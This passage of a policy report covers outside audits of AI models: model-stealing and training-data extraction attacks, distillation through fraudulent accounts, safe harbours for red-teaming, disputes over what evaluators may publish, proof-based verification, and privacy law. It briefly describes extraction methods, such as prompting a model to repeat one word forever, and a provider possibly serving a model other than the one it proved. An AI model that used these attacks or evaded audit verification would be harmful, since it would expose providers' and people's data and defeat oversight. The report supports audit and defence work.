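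### What answers have leaked

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known leak of a model's design. With less than $20 of queries, the team recovered the last layer of weights of two small OpenAI models. They also worked out the size of GPT-3.5-turbo's internal layers (its width), and OpenAI asked them not to publish the figure. The attack relied on output probabilities, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. One layer is not enough to copy a model, but OpenAI's request shows that it considered even the width worth protecting.

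Models can also repeat their training text. In late 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 getting ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 passages word for word. Most such text comes from the public web and isn't secret, though some contains personal data. The provider may still regard its choice of sources as a secret.

The commercially important thing that queries reveal is a model's behaviour. In distillation, a developer copies that behaviour by training a new model on the existing model's answers. Stanford researchers did this in 2023 with 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model, obtained for less than $500. Later work found that such imitations copied the original's style much better than its abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges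 with Claude.

Query access can expose proprietary information, though one hiring test with yes-or-no answers would give a competitor very little to copy.

### Whether an auditor adds to the risk

An audit of 50,000 long answers would produce about as much material as the Stanford team used, or about one three-hundredth of what Anthropic says the three companies took. If the audited model is sold to the public, a competitor who stole the auditor's records would save roughly the list price of the queries, which was $3,200 for Claude Fable 5.2 in the earlier budget. This seems a fair upper estimate of the harm from leaked answers if the auditor had only an ordinary account.

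The estimate doesn't hold for an auditor who sees things customers don't, such as a model's raw reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full reasoning from users. A developer who wants to imitate a model can learn much more from worked solutions than from final answers. For an unreleased model, even its existence or evaluation date may be valuable information.

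METR (2026) described in February how it protects confidential information about unreleased models. It refers to each model by a random codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating a model can generate or read its answers. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them against confirming that it lacks access to a model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models it does have access to.

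Attackers can still target an auditor. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but calls both incidents near-misses. Neither would have been much of a threat to a provider whose auditor held only answers from a public model, but both are reasons to check auditors' security before giving them anything more sensitive.

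### Separate restrictions, separate reasons

Providers restrict audits in several ways, and a good reason for one restriction may not justify another.

| Restriction | What it can protect | How it can harm an audit | A narrower version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage terms | Blocks copying and harmful use | Forbids the tests an auditor needs | Exempt good-faith testing |
| Account suspension | Stops misuse quickly | Ends a test halfway | Warn known auditors first and let them appeal |
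| Query cap | Slows copying | Leaves the result too uncertain | Set the cap from the audit's sample-size calculation |
| Withheld probabilities | Hides details of the model | Makes some tests need far more queries | Give them to auditors only |
| Confidentiality agreement | Keeps unreleased models secret | Stops the auditor from warning anyone | Add an end date and an exception for regulators |
| Control of publication | Removes secrets from reports | Lets the provider bury a bad result | Allow redactions only in listed categories |

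Usage terms commonly forbid customers from getting around safeguards, reverse-engineering the model or using its answers to build a competitor. Red teams have to get around safeguards, and even a fairness auditor might break the terms by accident. For example, the adaptive method of Hartmann and colleagues trains small stand-in models to reproduce the audited model's answers, which is a form of distillation. The stand-ins would be useless as competing products, but a ban on reverse engineering might still cover them.

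In the United States, breaking a website's terms now seems less likely to be a crime than it once did. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to test job websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that breaking those terms would not violate the federal computer crime law. A provider could still sue for breach of contract or close the account.

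Account suspension is probably a more common threat than legal action, because a provider can suspend an account without going to court. The artist Reid Southen reported that Midjourney, an image-generation company, banned him after he tested in late 2023 whether its model would reproduce film characters. A provider's automatic filters may not be able to tell an audit for dangerous abilities from an attack.

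Withholding output probabilities has been easier to justify since the 2024 attack, but it raises auditors' costs. Monitoring an endpoint for changes, for example, costs far less with probabilities than with text alone. Giving probabilities to a few vetted auditors would restore most of the benefit without reopening the leak to everyone.

### Safe harbours for good-faith testing

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues ask providers to make two promises to remedy the first two restrictions. Under the legal safe harbour, a provider would not sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting problems. Under the technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts. To keep attackers from misusing the technical safe harbour, an independent body could approve researchers in advance, or the provider could offer a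 fair appeal after a suspension. More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

When the paper was written, several leading companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, had safe harbours for security research. These mainly covered conventional security flaws, so researchers testing for bias or dangerous advice had less protection. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith, which greatly weakens that protection for researchers whose findings embarrass the company.

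The American government has offered only partial help. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research, but the policy defines such research in terms of security flaws. In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for research on AI bias and other harms, partly because the obstacles came from platforms' control over their own services rather than from copyright law. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it, but adoption is voluntary.

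A safe harbour protects auditors from punishment for querying models, but it doesn't entitle them to more queries, output probabilities or unreleased models, which depend on access rights. It does preserve the freedom that auditors with ordinary accounts usually have to publish without the provider's approval. Gao and colleagues, for example, did not need fourteen developers' consent to publish their hiring results.

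### Who controls publication

Auditors with deeper access have usually had to accept limits on what they publish. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements and, according to *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, had no right to tell outsiders what it found. The piece also says those pilots should not be called audits.

The terms improved over the next few years. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, so METR could see what the public would not. In the Frontier Risk Report of early 2026, the four participating companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. Confidentiality didn't prevent criticism. METR read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of another risk report. In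 May, METR (2026) concluded that part of that report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the staff survey it cited was weak evidence.

The dispute over publishing outside evaluations became public in October. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies had sought significant control over publication. They worried that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working inside the companies might take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

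A third person, who knew about past dealings with the labs, told Reuters that what a lab considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Some experts added that without agreed standards or laws, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine them.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies disputed parts of this picture. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications. It still reviewed reports from evaluators new to its models and had to approve them. OpenAI denied wanting approval over entire reports, and said it generally removed confidential details and let evaluators disclose any large cuts. One unnamed source said that both companies had wanted strict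 control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, which states that the labs already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If so, some labs accept less than strict control.

The published terms are less restrictive than those Reuters described. On 15 October Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team and gave up any veto over the team's publications. According to Сизов (2026), writing in Ukrainian in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic may require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is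 justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

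The rule on employees' statements could matter a lot. If an engineer tells an evaluator that a safety test didn't work, but nothing in the documents shows this and OpenAI won't confirm it, the evaluator can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

### When the secret is the evidence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information secret. Some could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. These call for different treatment because publishing instructions for an attack could hurt the public, while publishing how much computing power a company uses mostly hurts the company.

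The problem is hardest when the information a company wants to keep secret is also the measure of risk. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research is a safety concern because dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. But competitors may also learn which methods work from evidence of the speedup.

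Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, which sounds broader than the narrow categories it had announced in October. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

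Redactions matter more when experts could read the evidence differently. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't check whether they would have reached the same view. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows how much can depend on the wording. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a factor of two. This was not false, but it left out the uncertainty in the private version, which put the central estimate just below two, called that estimate more likely too high than too low, and added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

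A second evaluator with access to the full text could check the first one's reading without the text being published. A regulator could also receive the unredacted report. Both measures would reduce the public's dependence on one auditor's judgement, although each additional reader adds a risk of leaks.

Existing exceptions in trade secret law help only partly. American law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but a dangerous rate of progress may not violate any law. The EU directive also protects disclosures made in the public interest to reveal misconduct or wrongdoing, but an evaluator would risk a court deciding that the disclosure did not qualify.

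### Checking a result without seeing the model

Technical methods can reduce the conflict by letting an auditor verify an answer while the provider keeps its weights secret. One method uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read. It works in four steps:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on the code that will run the test.
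2. The processor signs a statement of which code it has loaded, and both sides check it.
3. The auditor sends encrypted questions and the provider sends encrypted weights, which the processor decrypts only inside the enclave.
4. Only the agreed result leaves the enclave.

AVERI's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite worked broadly like this. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, the slowdown was below 7% for typical language model queries. The weak point is physical access. In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract the secret keys that some Intel and AMD systems use to sign such statements. The computer's owner is best placed to do this, and in an audit the owner is usually the provider, so an auditor might want the machine in someone else's data centre.

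A zero-knowledge proof lets the auditor verify answers mathematically instead of trusting the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. For each query, it then computes a proof that a model with those weights produced the answer. The auditor can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights from it. A provider that changed the answer or used another model would have only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof.

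Until recently this was far too slow for large models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype that produces such proofs. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) reports a speed of 110 tokens a second on a single H100 for the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the code is open source and the overhead is 70 to 95 times.

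That overhead would be prohibitive for all of a provider's traffic, but not for an audit. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 would take about ten and a half days to produce proofs for the 100-million-token audit budgeted earlier, at a cost of about $760 if the chip rents for $3 an hour. A fairness audit with 400 answers of 2,000 tokens each would take about two hours. Both audits would take longer with a larger model. Check queries were poor at catching a provider that altered only two of 400 answers, whereas proofs for all 400 would expose both alterations.

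| | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor has to trust | The chip's maker and whoever guards the machine | The mathematics and the software |
| Slowdown | Below 7% in the 2024 benchmark | 70 to 95 times with FlashProve |
| Hides the weights from the auditor | Yes | Yes |
| Hides the questions from the provider | Yes | Not by itself |
| Shows that users get the same model | Only if it also covers users' answers | Only if it also covers users' answers |

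The last row describes the main limitation for an auditor. A provider could commit to a well-behaved model, prove every audit answer honestly, and serve the public something else. To prevent this, customers could be given the right to demand a proof for any answer they have already received. An auditor with an ordinary account could then request a few proofs, and the provider would not know in advance which answers it would have to prove. The provider would need to keep enough information about each answer to prove it later, and the proof would have to cover the system prompt as well as the weights.

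Neither method stops leaks through the answers, since the auditor still reads them. A provider can avoid these leaks by proving only a summary, for example that the gap between two groups is below 5 percentage points. Godinot and colleagues describe earlier designs of this kind, including one that reveals neither the model nor the data. They note that these designs typically need the provider's active cooperation and may require a lot of computing. An auditor who receives only the summary can't follow up a strange answer. For a hiring product, the proof would also have to cover the software that sorts applicants and applies the cut-off.

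## Personal data: users, test subjects and logs

Providers sometimes refuse access on the ground that it would invade the privacy of people whose information they hold. Query-only access seems to avoid this problem, because the auditor supplies the inputs and doesn't need to see any user's conversation. Gao and colleagues, for instance, invented every applicant in their hiring study. Cen and Alur list data privacy among the concerns that black-box access balances effectively. But an audit of past decisions, such as NTIA's example of checking loan recommendations for discrimination, might require data about the people who applied.

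This is an advantage when the auditor invents the inputs. But a model's answers can contain personal data, and invented inputs reveal little about how people use a product.

### How personal data enters a query-only audit

Models can repeat training text about real people. When Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked ChatGPT, 16.9% of the answers they checked contained memorised personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses. They designed the attack to extract memorised text, for example by asking the model to repeat one word forever, so an ordinary audit would find far less.

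An auditor has to query a model to test whether it leaks personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in a 2024 opinion that a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, including through queries, is insignificant. If the model reveals personal data during the test, the auditor then holds that data. Masking personal details before storing the answers protects the people concerned but makes the result harder for others to check.

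Some auditors may prefer real records as inputs, because invented CVs and medical histories can be neater than real ones. Each query then sends somebody's record to the provider, which may keep a copy. Changing the name helps, but an unusual career or illness can still identify a person.

Test accounts can also affect people who never agreed to take part. A recruiter may spend time on an invented applicant, or offer them an interview that a real applicant could have had. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI models to post more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit debating forum, without telling its members, to test how persuasive the models were. For some comments, a model first guessed the other person's age, sex and politics from their past posts. After protests, the researchers decided not to publish. An auditor might create this risk when testing a hiring product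 or a social media platform, but not when only chatting with a chatbot.

### Measuring discrimination without data on ethnicity

In a paired test, the auditor assigns a name to each invented applicant. To learn how a system treated real people, the auditor has to find out which group each person belongs to, and privacy law often gives this information its strictest protection.

A Dutch case shows why an auditor may need personal data as well as query access. From 2012 to 2023, the agency that pays student grants used a rule to help choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The rule used only a student's type of education, age and distance from the parental home (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*). Leaving aside unknown distances, there were 160 possible combinations, so an auditor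 could have learned the whole rule from 160 queries. But the answers alone wouldn't have shown any ethnic discrimination, because the auditor would also have needed to know which students fell into which combinations.

The agency had no data on ethnicity, so it asked the national statistics office for totals based on students' and parents' countries of birth. The office rounded these to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten. Holstege and colleagues then used software to divide 214,599 students into clusters with very different shares of high-risk scores:

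| Cluster | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| 1, university students only | 3% | 10% |
| 2, mostly in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| 3, more often in vocational education and living near their parents | 50% | 41% |

The software found the clusters without any ethnic data, but filling in the last column required the official totals. Without those totals, an auditor would have known that the rule singled out vocational students who lived near home, but would have had to guess their ethnic background. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

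Totals worked well here because everyone with the same combination got the same score. A chatbot's answer can depend on any detail in a message, so an auditor would find it much harder to decide which totals to ask for.

Guessing the protected attribute is another option, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues did with first names. Wrong guesses mix the groups together, which makes the gap between them look smaller. If the groups are equally large and the guesses are equally accurate for both,

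measured gap = (2a − 1) × true gap,

where a is the accuracy. Take the earlier example of a hiring tool with a gap of 8 points and a limit of 5. With the 94.2% accuracy of the first-name rule, the auditor would measure about 7.1 points on average. With 80% accuracy, the figure would be 4.8, and the tool would pass. An auditor who knows the accuracy can correct for it, but at 80% would need nearly three times as many records for the same precision.

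The law may also restrict auditors from guessing people's sensitive traits. New York City forbids such guesses in the audits it requires, and the EU's top court held in 2022 that data from which someone can deduce a sensitive trait gets the same protection as the trait itself.

### Three ways to test a medical chatbot

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a medical chatbot fails to send someone with an emergency to hospital. The auditor could get test messages from three places:

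| Source | What it shows about real use | Whose data it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cases | Only what the writers already knew | Nobody's, unless the writers copied real cases |
| Donated conversations | What the donors ask and how they write | The donors, and anyone they mention |
| The provider's logs | What users in general ask, and how often | Every user in the sample, and anyone they mention |

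Invented cases give the auditor the most control, because the auditor knows the right answer and can describe the same heart attack in a man and a woman. But good results on such cases may not carry over to real patients. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on ten medical scenarios. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In an experiment with 1,298 people, those who used the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without them. Tests with simulated patients did not predict this result. The participants were acting out invented illnesses, so auditors can use such experiments to learn something about real behaviour without exposing any patient's data.

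Some people agree to donate their conversations, as in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that users shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. Donors often reveal more than they might expect. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) found identifying details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. Someone who pastes in a relative's test results is also donating the relative's data. People with an illness they want to hide are probably less likely to donate, so the auditor may get too few of their conversations.

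The provider's logs are the best evidence of what users ask, but they also put the most people's privacy at risk. Users can still be identified after their names are removed. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches with users' names replaced by numbers, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches.

Providers can now analyse logs without anyone reading them. With Clio, a method Anthropic described in 2024, a model summarises conversations, then the system groups similar summaries and drops groups that come from too few users. In a test on invented conversations, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. But an outside auditor would depend on the provider to run it, and the dropped groups may include conversations about rare emergencies.

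For some questions, the auditor needs only one number from the logs. Suppose the chatbot misses 2% of emergencies that users describe clearly and 20% of those they describe vaguely. If 10% of the auditor's invented messages are vague, the audit finds a failure rate of 3.8%. If 60% of real messages about emergencies are vague, the true rate is 12.8%. The auditor can measure both failure rates with invented messages, ask the provider for the share of vague ones, and calculate

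failure rate = (share clear × 2%) + (share vague × 20%).

This works only if the provider reports the share honestly and if invented vague messages fail as often as real ones. The auditor could check both by reading a small random sample of conversations on the provider's premises.

### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. Anyone who uses such data needs a legal basis and a specific purpose, and may use only what that purpose requires. Cen and Alur note that even EU regulators must respect "necessity" and "proportionality" when they handle it. The GDPR prohibits the use of special categories of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. A medical chatbot's logs consist largely of health data. Sex and age aren't special categories, so comparing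 men and women is legally easier than comparing ethnic groups.

The AI Act contains an exception for detecting and correcting bias. As *It's complicated* (2025) explains, it originally applied only to high-risk systems, a class that includes hiring tools. An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the exception to a new Article 4a. Providers of other systems and models can now use it too, as can deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary, and all of these conditions apply:

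- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively
- technical limits prevent reuse, and safeguards such as replacing names with codes protect the data
- only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents that access
- no other party receives the data or gets access to them
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
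- its records explain why it needed the data

Article 4a doesn't mention external auditors, and its ban on access by other parties seems to rule out giving them the data. An auditor could write the test, have the provider run it, and receive only the totals, but would then have to trust the provider. The duty to delete the data also makes it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) concludes that reusing data collected to correct bias in recruitment for another purpose would break both the AI Act and the GDPR.

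In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies advised limiting such processing to what is strictly necessary and to a clearly defined scope, the National Law Review reports. The final text kept the strict necessity test but widened the scope considerably. The campaign group EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) counts the safeguards on sensitive data among those that the amendment "weakens or complicates". Article 4a allows the newly covered organisations to test for bias but does not require them to.

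The Digital Services Act gives outside researchers more help, entitling those who are vetted to data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) states that the Act creates a legal obligation to share the requested data, which is a valid basis under the GDPR, and that it also meets the GDPR's requirement for special categories of personal data. A provider therefore can't simply reply that the GDPR forbids disclosure.

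Researchers have to show that the data are necessary and proportionate to their purpose, and that they can protect the data. The regulator may require researchers to work in a secure processing environment, run by the provider or a third party, so that they never receive a copy. The environment's operator has to prevent unauthorised copying, give each researcher their own login, log all access, supply enough computing power, and monitor whether these measures work.

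Data requests can be demanding to prepare. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* points out that researchers have to request specific data without knowing what a company collects. The regulator normally has up to 80 working days to decide whether to pass on a request. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in September, have no section on researcher access.

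These rules will soon cover part of ChatGPT. The European Commission designated it a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has four months to comply (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). But according to Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, the designation covers only ChatGPT's information retrieval, not its conversational function. Researchers may therefore be unable to get records of medical conversations in which ChatGPT didn't search the web.

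### When privacy is a good reason to refuse

A provider has good reason to refuse an auditor who wants to take away identifiable conversations when less data would answer the audit's question. The Cambridge Analytica scandal began with an academic's personality quiz on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed the quiz, but it collected data on up to 87 million, most of them friends of the people who had agreed.

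Facebook used a similar argument much less convincingly in 2021, when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that sent the advertisements they saw to the researchers. Facebook cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, but the Commission replied publicly that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

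Courts have also looked for safer ways to give access. When The New York Times and other publishers demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations as evidence in a copyright lawsuit, OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand them over, with identifying details removed and strict limits on who could see them. The AOL case suggests that removing such details doesn't fully protect users, so their privacy also depends heavily on the limits on access.

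OpenAI reportedly pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations (Constantin, 2026). This undermines any claim that outsiders can never safely see them, although the contractors work under OpenAI's instructions and an independent auditor would not.

Privacy is rarely a good reason to refuse queries with invented inputs or to withhold totals for large groups. A provider that offers only totals may also be protecting itself. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms interpret "data" in the Digital Services Act narrowly, as aggregated and anonymised datasets that they have defined in advance. If a provider has never counted vague messages about emergencies, for example, an auditor who needs that count won't find it in the standard totals. A provider with a genuine privacy concern should be able to say who is at risk and suggest a safer way to answer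 the same question.

### What privacy protection costs in accuracy

| Remedy | What the auditor loses | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Invented inputs | Evidence of how users write and how common each situation is | Paired tests that change one detail |
| Totals only | Small groups, and details that the totals don't cover | Large groups and simple systems |
| On-site analysis | Little accuracy, but others can't easily repeat the work | Reading conversations and checking the provider's categories |
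| Differential privacy | Precision, especially for small groups | Publishing a few rates for large groups |

Rounding published totals is a simple way to protect the people counted in them, but it can ruin comparisons of small groups. If a table rounded to the nearest ten shows that a tool accepted 20 of 40 applicants, the true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 69%. The same rounding matters much less for larger groups, since a reported 2,000 of 4,000 puts the true rate within about a quarter of a percentage point of 50%.

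On-site analysis avoids this loss because the auditor works with the full records. However, if the provider runs the environment, it may learn from the access logs which records the auditor examined. An independent operator would be better if the provider might cheat.

Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that nobody can learn much about any one person from them. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. A method M satisfies the definition if, for every set of possible results S,

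P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise. For the acceptance rate of a group of known size n, a common method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/(nε). The table compares this with the ordinary sampling error for a rate near 50%, in percentage points:

| Group size | Sampling error | Noise at ε = 1 | Noise at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 83 |
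| 385 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

At ε = 1, the noise barely affects a result based on 385 people, but it makes an already weak result based on 17 people considerably worse. At ε = 0.1, the result for 17 people is useless. Small minorities are therefore the hardest groups to protect from both exposure and undetected discrimination.

Each published result also uses part of the privacy allowance. If an auditor publishes twenty rates about the same 385 people and divides a total ε of 1 equally among the rates, the noise in each rises to 7.3 points, more than the 5-point limit on the gap. Auditors who use differential privacy should therefore choose the few rates they most need before they analyse the logs.

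## What laws, contracts and voluntary agreements give auditors

A provider may be free to refuse an auditor even without a good reason. Some auditors have a legal right to access, which a regulator can enforce. Others have a contract with the provider and get the access it specifies. Everyone else has the same access as an ordinary customer, and the provider can close their accounts.

These were the main arrangements in early December 2026:

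| Arrangement | Who may test | Interface and depth | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission and experts it appoints | API, or deeper access that can include source code | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Evaluators whom the provider accepts | Queries, including to versions with few safeguards, and written reasoning | The provider may have to justify itself to the Commission |
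| EU Digital Services Act, yearly audit | An auditor whom the platform hires | Data, premises and answers to questions | A fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU Digital Services Act, research | Researchers whom a regulator has vetted | Data that the platform holds | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone the developer chooses | The developer decides | Nothing, unless the developer had promised access |
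| Illinois's SB 315 | An auditor whom the developer hires | A yearly audit of compliance | The developer breaks state law if it has no audit |
| White House accord | An auditor whom the company hires | The company and the auditor decide | No penalty |
| British and American government testers | The government institute | By agreement | No penalty |
| Embedded assessment | Organisations that the company invites | Whatever the agreement lists | The evaluator may be able to complain publicly |
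| Ordinary account | Anyone who accepts the terms | The public product or API | The customer loses access |

### European rights

The strongest right of access belongs to a regulator, the European Commission. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to check compliance if the provider's documents are insufficient, or to investigate risks on a European scale. It can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. A company with €10 billion in revenue could be fined up to €300 million for refusing access.

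A university or charity can't use this power itself. The Commission decides whether to open a case, though the Act's scientific panel can alert it to a dangerous model. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation.

The EU's code of practice offers outsiders more. It is voluntary, but providers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The relevant chapter, which covers only the most capable models, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). Providers are exempt, for example, if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

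The code also covers models already on the market. Signatories have to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They have to publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and they may not sue or suspend evaluators for testing that stays within certain limits. This protection is close to the safe harbour that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024. On paper, the code offers more than any other arrangement to an organisation with no existing relationship with the provider. But the provider applies the criteria and decides how many evaluators are adequate. A rejected organisation can complain to the Commission but has no right of its own to access.

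The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. This requirement will soon apply to ChatGPT's search function. The platform picks the auditor, but the auditor must not have sold it related services in the previous year, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result.

Vetted researchers can get data under the same Act, but it is unclear whether this right lets them run a platform's model on their own inputs. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for hindering researchers' access to public data. It had opened its investigation almost two years earlier.

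None of this helps someone who wants to test hiring software much yet. The AI Act classes such software as high-risk, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. National authorities will be able to demand documents and data from the software's providers, and equality bodies will be able to request a technical test if the documents aren't enough.

### American laws

American laws on the most advanced models mostly require developers to describe outside testing or pay for it, but don't entitle any particular outsider to do it. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both this requirement and the EU's rules. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of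 risks from internal use, normally every three months. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its published framework. But a developer that turns an evaluator away doesn't violate SB 53 unless its framework promised access.

Illinois went further than California in 2026 with SB 315, which obliges large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The law also sets requirements for access, record-keeping and publication, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a summary by the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group. But the audit concerns whether the developer complies with the law. An auditor could check much of that from documents and interviews, so a company could probably pass without the auditor querying its models.

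The other state laws of 2026 that the Transparency Coalition describes concern who may audit rather than what developers have to show them:

- California's SB 813 tells a state agency to convene working groups on standards for organisations that verify AI systems.
- California's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.
- Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to study how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

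A register could keep out incompetent auditors. But if "AI audit" were defined broadly, AB 1405 could also stop an academic from testing a chatbot through an ordinary account.

The Illinois law has no federal equivalent, and the FRONTIER Act is still only a proposal. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed rules could protect AI companies more than people. It gives the example of New York City's hiring law, which was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

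### The White House accord

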